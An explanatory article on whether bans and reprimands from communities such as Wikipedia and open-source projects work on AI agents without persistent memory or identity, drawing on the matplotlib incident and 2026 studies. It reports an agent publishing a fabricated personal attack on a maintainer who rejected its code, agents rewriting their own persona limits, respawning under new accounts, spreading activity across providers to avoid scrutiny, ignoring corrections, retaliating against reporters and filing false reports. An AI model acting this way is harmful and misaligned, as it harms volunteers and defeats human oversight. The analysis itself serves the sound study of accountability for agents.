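# Community sanctions against AI agents that lack a persistent identity or memory

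## How community sanctions work and what they assume about the offender

Wikipedia, open-source software projects and similar online communities enforce their own rules by sanctioning those who break them. A sanction is a penalty or restriction, such as a reprimand, the loss of a privilege, a ban or a damaged reputation. Volunteers developed these sanctions for people and now also use them on AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act over many steps without a person approving each one. It can open an account, edit an encyclopedia article or send code to a software project. What effect does a ban or a reprimand have on an agent that may not remember it and can return under another name?

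Whether a community sanction works on an AI agent depends on what the community wanted from the sanction and which parts of the agent it reaches. In early 2026, an agent published an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python plotting library, after he rejected its code. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he described the agent as "ephemeral, editable" and endlessly copyable. These are separate properties, and they undermine different sanctions.

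### What a community gets from a sanction

Sometimes the community only wants the offender to know the rule. Suppose a newcomer to Wikipedia adds a politician's birth date without a source. An experienced editor removes it and leaves a message with a link to the sourcing policy. The newcomer loses only that edit and cites sources in later ones.

Deterrence prevents a breach by making the would-be offender expect a penalty. If a software project withdraws merge rights from anyone who skips code review, a contributor in a hurry will wait for a reviewer because he wants to keep those rights, and nobody has to punish him.

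Incapacitation prevents further breaches by removing the ability to act. When a Wikipedia administrator blocks an account that keeps replacing articles with insults, the site's software rejects the account's next edit, whether or not the vandal is sorry or has noticed the block. A sanction can also warn other people. If a maintainer closes a submission and publicly states that the contributor made up the test results, other projects can find that statement when they look up the contributor's name.

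A week's block on Wikipedia usually stops the edits, names the rule that was broken, tells the editor what to avoid in future, and leaves a record in a public log. With a human offender, nobody needs to know which of these effects made the block work. With an agent, some of them can occur without the others. The block still stops the account from editing, but the agent may not remember the next day what it was supposed to avoid.

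Communities also tend to start with small penalties. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared groups of farmers, fishers and herders that had managed shared resources for generations. In 1990 she listed graduated sanctions, which are penalties that depend on the seriousness and context of the offence, among the features of the groups that lasted. In her chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Property Rights and Land Policies* (2009), she noted that the first penalty was often too small to make rule-breaking unprofitable. She interpreted it as information for the offender, who learns that others noticed the offence and still extend their trust.

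An offender who does not remember a first penalty cannot learn from it. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) starts from this problem and proposes rules for a knowledge base that AI agents maintain together. Because an agent sanctioned in one round may not know about the sanction in the next, Johnson would have software enforce every restriction rather than rely on the agent to change its behavior. The reasoning is sound, but Johnson's simulation of 100 agents did not test the graduated sanctions.

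### The parts of an agent

People use "the agent" to refer to a collection of parts that last for very different lengths of time. The matplotlib agent, for example, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program for running agents on one's own computer. OpenClaw is a useful example because it keeps much of an agent in plain text files.

An AI agent's lowest layer is its model weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine what text the model produces. The model provider, the company or project that trains the model, sets them, and thousands of unrelated agents may run on the same weights. Reading a reprimand does not change them. Further training can, but somebody has to decide to do it. In *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026) point out that such training can move information into the weights that an agent would otherwise hold elsewhere. The weights are also not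 a fixed target for a community's sanctions. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the hypothetical case of a developer who responds to a sanction against "Model A" by deploying "Model A.1", with a one percent shift in its parameters and a clean reputation.

The agent gets its instructions from its operator, the person or organisation that sets it up and can switch it off. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes one file for the operating rules and another for the persona and its limits, both of which the program loads at the start of every session. The agent can often rewrite these files. Under OpenClaw's default text, the agent may change its persona file and is asked only to tell the user.

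A session is one continuous run of the agent. When it ends, the agent keeps only what was saved outside the model. During the session, the model works from its context, which consists of the instructions, the messages so far and the results of its tools. A reprimand reaches the model as part of this context. The program builds a new context each time the agent starts, and Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* documents a set-up in which a timer starts the agent about every thirty minutes.

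Most of what an agent carries over between sessions is in memory files, which it saves and reads back later. According to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, the model remembers only what has been saved to disk. The agent keeps dated notes. After a reset, the program loads the notes from today and yesterday, and the agent has to search for older ones. A background process copies what seems worth keeping to a long-term file. It leaves out material from untrusted sources, so a stranger's rebuke does not get into long-term memory that way.

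OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default set of operating rules, tells the agent to load its long-term memory file only in private sessions with its operator, never in group chats. An agent reprimanded in a public channel could therefore record the lesson in that file and not see it when it next enters the channel. It could also write the lesson into its operating rules, which load every time, and the template directs it to do so. Whether an agent remembers a reprimand thus depends largely on how its operator set it up and what it wrote down.

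An AI agent can retain information across sessions even when its underlying model cannot. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, a model with no memory of its own across sessions. The software around Ada inserts a description of its identity, including eleven explicit values, and retrieves notes from earlier sessions. The paper reports that all of Ada's continuity comes from outside the model, whose weights do not change. However, OpenClaw warns operators that an agent's written memory does not enforce policy, and refers them to access controls for that.

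A ban acts on the account, which is how a platform identifies an agent. OpenClaw stores logins separately from the folder that holds the persona and memory files. It recommends that operators back up that folder and explains how to copy it to another machine. This arrangement has good practical reasons, but it also lets an operator attach the same persona and memories to a different login. Respawning, or restarting an agent after a sanction under a new account or from a fresh copy, requires little more than that.

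Some agents also have cryptographic keys, which are secret numbers used to sign messages so that anyone can check whether two messages came from the same holder. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) envisages some agents with their own main key and others with a key derived from that of a human or corporate owner. A derived key can lead a community back to the owner even after the agent's account is gone. An agent's own key shows only that the same holder is still signing, and a new one is easy to make.

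Even an agent's model can change while the rest of the agent stays the same. When a model provider's service fails, OpenClaw can try another saved login and then another model from the operator's list, continuing with the same transcript, according to its *Model failover* page. Nous Research's *Fallback Providers* describes how Hermes Agent, a rival program, can also switch provider and model mid-session. A maintainer could begin an argument with one model and finish it with another without knowing. Yoshizawa and Kanai expect most of an agent's memories to survive such a change, though the new model may use them differently. For example, a saved note about not arguing with maintainers would still be in the file, but its effect would depend on the new model.

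The table below takes the usual case, in which a platform bans the account and the operator keeps the agent's files.

| Part | When the session ends | After a ban | After a change of model | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Stay | Stay | Change | Model provider; also the operator, if the weights are public |
| Instructions | Stay | Stay | Stay, but the new model may follow them differently | Operator, often the agent |
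| Session context | Goes, apart from any saved transcript | Stays until the session ends | Usually carries over | Operator, agent, and anyone whose messages the agent reads |
| Memory files | Stay | Stay | Stay, but the new model may use them differently | Operator and agent |
| Account | Stays | Goes, or loses some rights | Stays | Platform; the operator can open another |
| Cryptographic keys | Stay | Stay | Stay | Whoever holds them |
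| Operator | Stays | Stays | Stays | Changes only if someone else takes the agent over |
| Model provider | Stays | Stays | May change | Operator, by choosing another model |

A ban removes one of the eight parts. Everything from which the operator could rebuild the offender is still there.

### Three defects, and the conditions a sanction needs

An agent can lack memory, have a replaceable identity, or have no accountable operator, and each of these defects can occur without the others. People who say that agents "can't be held accountable" tend to conflate the three.

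Suppose a well-known company runs a documentation bot from a verified account and lets it keep no files between sessions. The bot won't remember a reprimand, but a ban would work because the company cannot easily get a second verified account, and an email to the company may well get the bot's instructions changed. Now suppose a graduate student runs an agent that keeps careful memory files and has her name and address on its profile, on a site where opening a new account takes a minute. The agent will remember a reprimand and the student is answerable for what it does, but she could get around a ban by opening another account. In a third case, an anonymous operator runs an agent with a good memory and a valuable record built over several years under one name. A ban would mean losing that record, but the community has nobody to bill when the agent breaks something.

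How replaceable an account is depends only partly on the price of a new one. In the economic model in *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an agent that misbehaves loses the future business its reputation would have brought and pays whatever it costs to return to useful activity. Reputation keeps the agent honest only if these losses, together with any financial penalty, outweigh what it gains by cheating. An account that was free to open may therefore be expensive to abandon once it has a long record, though not when it is new. The paper treats the missing link between a visible identity and an accountable party as a related but separate concern, because it also lets one party run many agents at once.

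A community that has found an agent's operator still has to work out which agent to sanction. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) calls the link from an AI's actions to a human "thin" identity, and the ability to tell agents apart as lasting units with coherent goals "thick" identity. It illustrates why thick identity matters with twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If the twins are content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to everything so that Betty can carry on, and only a penalty on both will work. Copies of one agent with the same instructions seem much like this second pair. Banning one copy does little to hinder their shared goal while another is still running.

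The twins also show that the offender must have a motive to avoid the penalty, a condition separate from names or files. Arbel and colleagues think capable agents will have this motive, because an agent that pursues goals will adjust to anything it learns of that helps or hinders those goals. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), however, describes a simulated society in which an agent named Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in one study and went on offending. Anchor could read the sanctions, but it was instructed in its profile to create conflict, and in its reasoning it treated each report against it as more conflict rather than as something to avoid. One agent with such a profile is little evidence about agents in general, but it shows that an agent can know about a penalty without minding it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) says it is unknown whether disapproval from other agents,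 a milder signal, changes an agent's later conduct, and that the effect may differ for sub-agents that exist only for a single task.

The next table shows how these conditions apply to each of the four functions. In the table, "memory" means that the information is in the agent's context when it acts, whether it comes from the agent's own past or from a posted rule. Where a penalty falls on the operator, the operator rather than the agent has to know about it and want to avoid it.

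| Function of the sanction | Memory | Motive to avoid the penalty | Name that is costly to replace | Link to a responsible party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the offender the rule | Needed | Not needed, if the agent is disposed to follow rules it knows | Not needed | Can stand in for memory, if the operator adds the rule to the instructions |
| Deterrence | Needed | Needed | Needed, unless the penalty falls on the operator | Needed, if the penalty is to fall on the operator |
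| Incapacitation | Not needed | Not needed | Needed, or the agent comes back | Helps, since the operator can switch the agent off |
| Warning others | Not needed in the offender | Not needed | Needed, or the warning sticks to an abandoned name | Helps, since the warning can follow the operator to a new name |

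## What happens to a rebuke when the session ends

A maintainer's rebuke may change what an agent does for the rest of the session. It affects later sessions only if the agent saved the rebuke in a file that it reads again, or if the operator saw it and changed the agent's instructions. A model provider might also train a new model on similar cases, but this is rare and would happen much later.

The matplotlib case shows where this path can fail, because the agent blogged about its work and a person claiming to be its operator later released its instructions.

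### The matplotlib case

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer matplotlib maintainer who writes The Shamblog, had found a way to make a small part of the library run faster. He left the change for a beginner and wrote it up as a "good first issue", the label open-source projects give to tasks for newcomers. According to The Shamblog, the write-up and speed tests took him longer than the change would have. An agent that went by the name MJ Rathbun then submitted code for it through an account called crabby-rathbun. Shambaugh closed the submission on 11 February 2026. He had set the task aside for people, and matplotlib's policy required a human who could show that they understood any new code.

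Within hours, the agent published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The Shamblog recounts that the agent had searched Shambaugh's past contributions for signs of hypocrisy and the internet for personal information about him. The post attributed his decision to insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. The agent then wrote "Judge the code, not the coder" in a comment under the closed submission, with a link to the post. The programmer Willison (2026) quoted the comment on his blog.

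Shambaugh rebuked the agent fairly gently. He told it that publicly accusing a maintainer of prejudice was wholly inappropriate, and that it should have left a comment asking for an explanation. He wrote that personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would hold off this time. He added that whoever had deployed the agent was responsible. An apology post followed, though the attack stayed online.

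The agent also carried on working. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) records that it submitted code to SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, whose contributors recognised the account and warned their mailing list. Willison found it still active across a set of projects after the apology. The Shamblog's record of its GitHub activity shows that it was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 continuous hours, and that the attack came eight hours into that period.

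The agent was still running six days after the attack, and around then someone anonymously claimed to be its operator. Nobody has verified the account. In messages The Shamblog published, the operator called the project a "social experiment" in whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, set its own reminders and keep a blog, which the operator could read instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a maintainer's comment, the operator usually told it to respond by itself. When it reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator wrote, "you should act more professional".

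That is the only correction the operator reports. The agent's account later posted a comment mentioning guidance to "not waste tokens arguing" with maintainers, but the agent also claimed to have given itself that guidance, and Shambaugh thought the comment was too confused to rely on.

Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, which hosts the projects, to keep the account as a public record. The Shamblog reports that the account then fell silent, but gives no cause.

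The operator also released the agent's persona file, SOUL.md. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Don't let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". A passage near the end began "Each session, you wake up fresh" and described the agent's files as its memory. The operator's advice to be more professional would therefore last only until the end of the session unless the agent wrote it down, while "Don't stand down" would load again at the start of the next one.

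### Who the rebuke was addressed to

Shambaugh gave a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an agent. Before the operator came forward, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* had argued that there was no way to tell from the available information. The activity record is decent evidence against a person doing everything by hand, but it can't rule out someone stepping in for an hour or two. Shambaugh acknowledged this in an interview with the Casualty Actuarial Society, *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, but still called the operator's hands-off account "more probable than not".

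The 75% covers two possibilities. The operator may have written the combative persona file more or less as published. Then Shambaugh's comment conflicted with the operator's own instructions, and the lasting remedy was for the operator to change them. The agent may instead have rewritten the file bit by bit, since the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" had got into it. A rebuke might then have influenced the next edit, leading the agent to add a line about courtesy or one about hostile maintainers. Shambaugh thought the truth probably lay between the two.

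If the operator ordered the attack, the agent's memory hardly matters, because the operator can remember criticism. The operator read it, or could have, and kept the agent running. Memory also hardly matters if a human was posing as an agent, since Shambaugh was then in effect rebuking that person directly. In both cases, anonymity protected the offender.

It is hard to say whether the rebuke worked. The agent apologised and made no second attack of this kind. But Shambaugh's comment, the operator's message and many remarks from strangers all reached it at around the same time, and the only public logs cover its GitHub activity. The apology also came within the same 59-hour stretch as the attack, so it may show only that the agent responded to text still in its context.

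### Between the comment and the memory file

Text in the current session can fail to correct an agent, or even make things worse. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small language models on tool calls, the commands through which an agent operates other software. Once a failed call and its error message were in the transcript, all six models became more likely to repeat that call. When the models always chose the most probable text, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure. Most of the effect came from having the call in the transcript, and little from what the error message meant. An error message to a small model is very different from a maintainer's reprimand to a large one, but quoting an agent's offending words in a reprimand may still make the agent more likely to repeat them.

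A rebuke can also disappear before the session ends, because the program running the agent summarises the earlier part of a session that grows too long for the model's context. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) gives the example of a summary that omits the instruction "Do not delete any emails", after which the agent may delete some. A session can also stay open while the agent is paused. In the set-up used for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), OpenClaw kept one session per agent open between timed starts. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours could have been one long session or many short ones.

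A rebuke outlasts the session only if something saves it to a file, and the agent usually decides whether to do so. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested what agents choose to save. They ran 1,600 tasks on OpenClaw and Hermes Agent with sixteen models. In each task, a simulated user made a dubious claim during a five-turn chat. The researchers then wiped the conversation and asked three questions in a new session, so the claim could carry over only through the agent's own notes. Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where the agent had saved it and 35.6% of runs where it had not.

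A saved note influences later sessions, but agents saved some kinds of statement far more often than others. OpenClaw agents saved a claim in 77% of runs when the user framed it as a procedure for future tasks, and in 7% when the user framed it as an opinion. For Hermes Agent the figures were 57% and 23%. The claims were not rebukes and came from the agent's own user, so the result applies only loosely to community rebukes. It still suggests that an agent is more likely to save "before you answer a closed submission, ask the maintainer for the reason" than "that was out of line".

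An agent's notes may differ from what it was told. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for instance by turning a passing opinion into a settled fact. In 25%, it left out who had made the claim. Similarly, an agent could record a maintainer's request about one project as a general rule, or as a rule with no named author, so that it wouldn't know whom to ask about exceptions later.

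MJ Rathbun's second post about the dispute, on "two hours of war" over gatekeeping, ended with a list headed "What I Learned". The Shamblog reproduces the list, which includes "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". It is not publicly known whether these lessons went into the agent's memory files, but if they did, they would have made the next dispute worse.

Deleting a bad lesson may not get rid of it either. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop in which an agent acts on a mistaken rule, stores a record of what it did, and later derives the same rule again from that record. They found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this account, which is weaker evidence than observing the loop directly. They also compared kinds of memory on held-out tasks. With the model Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks,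 agents succeeded 33.3% of the time when they kept both past records and the rules drawn from them, 41.6% when they kept only the records, and 54.7% when they worked out fresh guidance for each task and then discarded it. That advantage did not hold with Gemma-4-31B on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, where keeping both did slightly better, at 56.3% to 54.1%.

### Instruction files that the agent can rewrite

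An agent can also write a lesson into the files that hold its standing instructions, as *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) confirmed from OpenClaw's code. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) adds that OpenClaw inserts these files on every turn and by default cuts each one off at 20,000 characters, so a lesson in the part that gets cut has no effect.

The same permission lets an agent weaken its own limits, and MJ Rathbun's persona file kept OpenClaw's default line "This file is yours to evolve". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* cites the matplotlib case as its reason for denying the experimental agents write access to their persona files, and calls MJ Rathbun's personality drift "documented". That overstates the evidence, since Shambaugh offered self-editing as one possible explanation. The precaution is still sensible, but an agent that cannot edit its persona can neither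 remove a line about courtesy nor add one after a rebuke. The operator has to make those changes, and MJ Rathbun's operator was, by their own account, hardly watching the agent.

### Whether agents follow a correction they have kept

Two experiments from 2026 measured whether an agent that has received a correction in one session follows it in another.

*Decision Context* (Vahdat and Vaezipoor, 2026) introduces DC-Bench, a test with 71 scenarios from financial analysis and customer support. In a typical scenario, a user corrects the agent's work on one company, and a new session then asks about another company. The agent has to apply the correction to a case it has not seen, rather than just recite it. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 five times per scenario, and another model judged the results.

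In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) went through 32 very long transcripts of people working with coding agents and found 142 cases in which an agent violated a user's correction. From these they made 19 new tasks with 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files, and gave the tasks to six models. The table shows how often agents in each experiment did what the earlier corrections asked.

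| What the agent had in the later session | DC-Bench | Coding-agent tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from earlier sessions | 10% | 31.6% |
| A general-purpose memory product | 12% (Mem0), 15% (Zep) | 42.5% (Mem0) |
| Raw excerpts from earlier sessions | 55% | Not tested |
| All the corrections, written as rules | Not tested | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules, delivered at the right step (DC-Bench) or checked during the task (coding) | 95% | 70.1% |

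The first row is above zero because agents without memory did some of the right things anyway. In the fourth row, which is the most relevant to a community, the coding agents could see every correction and still failed nearly half the checks. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction, repeated it in their plans, and then finished the job without following it. Vahdat and Vaezipoor found something similar within a single session. With the original conversation still in context, agents complied 69% of the time on the 54 scenarios where this comparison made sense, although some of those scenarios depended on tool-use patterns that no user had stated.

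The high figures in the last row come from systems that turn corrections into short commands and supply or check them when they apply. Each team tested its own system on its own benchmark, so the 95% figure is probably overstated. In a second test, Zhou and colleagues had simulated users correct agents during a set of learning tasks, froze what the agents had stored, and gave them new tasks without further correction. On one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol violated every applicable preference without memory and 39.2% of them with the team's system, while its task score stayed about the same.

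When Vahdat and Vaezipoor attached a one-sentence reason to each rule, compliance stayed flat or fell slightly on every model they tested, apparently because the model evaluated the reason and sometimes overrode the rule. Yet people usually give reasons when they reprimand each other, and Shambaugh's reply to MJ Rathbun consisted mostly of reasons.

In both experiments, the agent's own user corrected it. A maintainer is a stranger to the agent, and the software around an agent often handles strangers' words differently. The background process that fills OpenClaw's long-term memory leaves out untrusted material, as the previous section described. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's system records who gave each correction, and when two conflict, it gives priority to the one from the person now giving the task. If a maintainer asks an agent to stop arguing and its operator tells it to push back, the agent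 will follow the operator's rule the next time the operator gives it a task. The percentages in the table are therefore a better guide to what an operator could achieve than to what a community could.

### Corrections that reach every copy

Agents are easier to correct than people in one respect, because a single correction can reach many of them. A rebuke to a careless human contributor teaches that person, but the next careless person has to learn the lesson separately. An operator who runs fifty agents from one instruction file can add a line to it, and all fifty will load that line in their next sessions. A model provider that trains better conduct into a model changes every agent that moves to the new version, including agents whose operators have never heard of the dispute.

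The evidence partly supports this optimism. Mao and colleagues found large differences between generations of models. With Hermes Agent, GPT-5.5 went along with the user's dubious claim in later answers at a rate of 70.8%, compared with 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol. This improvement did not require anyone to correct the agents one at a time. But across the newest models in the study, saving a claim made failure 2.4 times as likely, so the contents of the files still mattered despite better training.

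Operators can now train lessons into a model too, if its weights are public. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) had agents on Qwen models review their own failures, write practice examples and use them to train a small add-on to the model, leaving the original weights unchanged. Training took about a minute and a half on one high-end chip. The resulting file was about 85 megabytes for a 27-billion-parameter model and could presumably be copied to other agents running the same model. Success on GAIA, a set of research tasks for AI assistants, rose from 38.8% to 55.8%. Lessons trained this way beat the same lessons placed in the context by 10.3 percentage points.

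That method needs a clear signal that the agent failed, such as GAIA's check of a short answer, and a dispute with a maintainer provides no such check. The software also picks an add-on by comparing the new task with old ones, and agents did worse with the wrong add-on than with none. A lesson about taking rejection well would have to load for a task described as "speed up this function", which doesn't mention rejection.

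An edited instruction file reaches every copy that uses it, but the coding-agent experiment shows that far from all of them obey it. It also matters who makes the edit. Mao and colleagues tested remedies on only one model, MiniMax-M3. OpenClaw's failure rate fell from 37.9% to 35.1% when the user took back a claim in conversation, and to 31.6% when the user asked the agent to correct or delete the saved note. Even after these requests, about three quarters of the saved claims were still in the notes. An operator can delete the line from the file without asking the agent.

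MJ Rathbun's account once argued that an operator could do little to an autonomous agent "beyond adding a system prompt note", a line in its standing instructions. Such a note would have been the only correction certain to load in every later session. The operator could also have locked the persona file, required approval for blog posts, or switched the agent off.

A community such as Matplotlib has no access to an operator's files or a provider's training, so it has to persuade someone who does. MJ Rathbun's operator was anonymous and, in Shambaugh's view, too interested in how the experiment would turn out to stop it. Appealing to a model provider was no more promising, because the operator reported switching between models from several companies so that none of them could see everything the agent was doing. A complaint to any one company would have covered only part of the agent's conduct,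 and retraining that company's model would not have changed the others.

A project controls its own pages, so it can put its rules where an agent will come across them at the start of a task. The agent then needs no memory of earlier rebukes. Matplotlib had done this. Shambaugh pointed out to MJ Rathbun that it could have learned from the contributing guide or the comments on the issue that the project was not accepting AI contributions there.

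## Whether punishment deters an agent that knows about it

An agent can have a rule in its context, know the penalty for breaking it, and still break it. Punishment deters an agent only if the agent also acts to avoid the penalty.

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker argued that a calculating person obeys a rule when the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write this condition for firms that could collude as

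pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round, p is the probability that the evidence leads to enforcement, and S is the loss from enforcement. The same calculation applies to a software project. If an agent saves an hour by skipping the tests, and the maintainers catch one such case in five, the penalty must be at least as bad for the agent as losing five hours.

It is hard to tell how much a penalty matters to an agent. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* lists some possible penalties, including a lower score, the loss of tools or shared memory, and exclusion from the group. Each matters only if it interferes with the agent's goals, which come mostly from its prompt. An agent told to fix as many bugs as possible loses something when a project stops accepting its code. An agent told to start arguments, even one running on the same model,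 may lose nothing from a public reprimand and may even count it as a success.

The loss can also fall on someone other than the agent. If a project fined the operator, the fine would influence the agent's choices only if the agent was trying to save the operator money.

### A simulated town with crimes and sanctions

The most direct test of deterrence is the simulated society in *Guardrails Between Agents*, which Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin published in November 2026. The society is a smaller version of a town that Akkil, Kokku and colleagues built in *Emergence World* (2026) to observe agents over long periods. Agents in the original town could file complaints at a police station, but nothing happened to the offender. *Guardrails Between Agents* tests what changes when offenders face consequences.

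The town had ten agents and 25 places. All the agents ran on the same Grok model, which does not reason before it answers, and each had its own profile. An agent took one turn per game hour and chose from 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, voting and working. Four of the tools were crimes: punching, intimidating, stealing credits and setting fire to a building. Each punch or act of intimidation earned the offender 80 points of Influence, a score that determined the pay for a shift of work. A theft brought in up to 40 credits, which agents needed to recharge their energy.

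Study 2 compared a town without enforcement to two towns with it, and also tested software that refused the crimes outright. In the first enforced town, victims and witnesses could report a crime, and the software upheld a correct report with a probability taken from New South Wales police statistics, ranging from 6.5% for arson to 48.6% for intimidation. In the second, each action left a signed record, so the software upheld every report that matched a real crime. It then sanctioned the offender immediately. Agents sanctioned for intimidation lost 210 Influence, but the paper gives no figure for the other crimes. Each agent's prompt accurately described how enforcement worked in its town. Agents could also read their sanctions, although the paper reports little about what they remembered from one hour to the next.

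In Study 2, an agent had to walk to the police station to make a report, and few did. Study 3 repeated the two enforced conditions but let agents report from anywhere. The table shows totals over five runs for each condition. Runs lasted three game days in Study 2 and two in Study 3.

| | Study 2, no enforcement | Study 2, witnesses | Study 2, signed records | Study 3, witnesses | Study 3, signed records |
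|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crimes | 191 | 267 | 260 | 154 | 118 |
| Crimes by Anchor | 152 | 249 | 251 | 126 | 107 |
| Crimes by the other nine agents | 39 | 18 | 9 | 28 | 11 |
| The same, per game day | 2.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Reports | 3 | 43 | 11 | 50 | 39 |
| Reports upheld | 0 | 17 | 11 | 21 | 36 |

Study 2 recorded more crimes under enforcement, but this doesn't show that punishment causes crime. Runs with identical rules had very different totals, such as 123 crimes in one run with signed records and 2 in another. Nearly all of the difference between conditions came from Anchor, the agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", partly through "physical confrontations".

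In the clearest result, from Study 3, the sanctioned agent committed another crime after 18 of the 21 sanctions in the witness condition and 31 of the 36 in the signed-record condition. The median gap was one game hour, or one turn. Seven of the eight sanctions without a later crime came in the last two hours of a run, when there was little time left to offend. Anchor received nearly all of these sanctions and committed 233 crimes in about 480 hours of play, or roughly one every two hours, so a one-hour gap after a sanction is no sign that it slowed down.

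### Why the sanctions did not stop Anchor

One possible reason is that the penalty was too small. Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared the expected loss from intimidation with the gain of 80 Influence. Agents reported about a third of crimes, so the expected loss was about 69 Influence with signed records and about 34 with witnesses. In both towns, a perfectly rational agent that wanted Influence would also have kept intimidating others. For the average offence to lose Influence, agents would have had to report 38% of intimidations with signed records, instead of 33%, and 78% with witnesses.

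Anchor's profile is the more convincing explanation. All ten agents had the same model and faced the same gains and penalties, yet nine of them rarely offended. The researchers also ran some towns in which Influence had no effect. Crime fell in three of the six pairs of runs and rose in the other three, as one would expect if the agents had never cared much about Influence. Since Anchor treated reports against it as more of the conflict it sought, S in the condition above may have been zero or negative, in which case no increase in p would have deterred it.

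The study is therefore a hard but narrow test of deterrence. It used one model, chosen because an earlier Grok town had been the most violent, and its main offender had a goal that being punished could advance. Five runs per condition are few when runs vary this much, and the researchers did no significance tests. Two of them designed the system that signs the records, and all three designed its rules for blocking crimes, so they had an interest in how punishment compared with blocking. They registered their hypotheses before the main runs and published every run, which reduces the concern about selective reporting.

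### Whether the threat deterred the other nine

Deterrence looks more plausible for the rest of the town. In Study 2, the other nine agents committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 with witnesses and 9 with signed records. Hardly any of them can have learned from being punished, since in Study 3 only three sanctions were against agents other than Anchor. If this was deterrence, it came from the threat of punishment or from seeing Anchor sanctioned.

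Agents may have responded to the wording of their prompts and not to any calculation about being caught. The prompt in the signed-record town said that "a reported crime is always proven", while the prompt in the witness town said only that it might be. A prompt that emphasizes crime and proof might make a model behave more carefully even if nobody enforced anything. Hyland-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the two explanations, and suggest pairing each kind of proof with the other town's prompt.

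The comparison between the studies also fits the deterrence account poorly. With witnesses, agents reported about twice as large a share of crimes in Study 3 as in Study 2, and the increase with signed records was larger still. The nine nevertheless offended more in both conditions, when deterrence would predict that they offend less. With witnesses, their rate reached 2.8 crimes a day, slightly above the rate without any enforcement in Study 2. This comparison is rough because Study 3 had shorter runs and no town without enforcement. The best evidence for deterrence is that the nine committed fewer crimes with signed records than with witnesses in both studies, but the counts are small enough that one unusual run could account for much of the gap.

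### Retaliation and false reports

Punishment usually depends on somebody reporting the offence, and the reporter may suffer for it. In Study 2, offenders committed 28 crimes in the witness condition against agents that had reported them, and 33 in the signed-record condition, 25 of those in a single run. In Study 3, the figures were 15 and 17. Hyland-Wood and colleagues call this retribution. However, Anchor attacked so many agents that some of its victims would have been reporters by chance, and the paper doesn't compare these figures with attacks on the same agents before they reported. The figures do at least show that a successful report did not protect the reporter.

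The matplotlib case is an example of the risk. Shambaugh only applied his project's rule, and the agent responded by attacking him in public. A volunteer who expects such an attack may close the next submission without giving a reason, or leave it for someone else. Either choice would lower p, the chance that a breach leads to a penalty.

An agent can also use reports to harm other agents. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) simulated agents that marketed products on social media, competed as chatbots or fished in a shared lake. Half of each population was well behaved. The other half either ran on a model trained on bad advice and insecure code or had a prompt that told them to win at all costs, which in some versions included hints about abusing reports. At first, any report removed the accused agent for the rest of the simulation.

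In the marketing and chatbot simulations, the badly trained agents filed many false reports against their rivals, although nobody had trained them to misuse reports. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishery simulation, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because a neighbour who overfished was a threat to their own catch. A few bad agents also threatened competitors or tried to recruit others to file reports.

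Checking each report before acting on it helped in all twelve combinations of simulation and bad agent. Removing anyone whose report failed the check was less dependable, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes. The steadiest design gave every reporter a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f))

Here v is the number of reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. A new reporter starts with a reliability of two thirds. With k at 3 and no valid reports, reliability falls to one third after one false report, one sixth after two and about one tenth after three. Reports from unreliable agents count for little, but a false report never removes the agent that made it. This design came first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations. It assumes that the reporter keeps its name, since an agent that opened a new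 account would return to two thirds.

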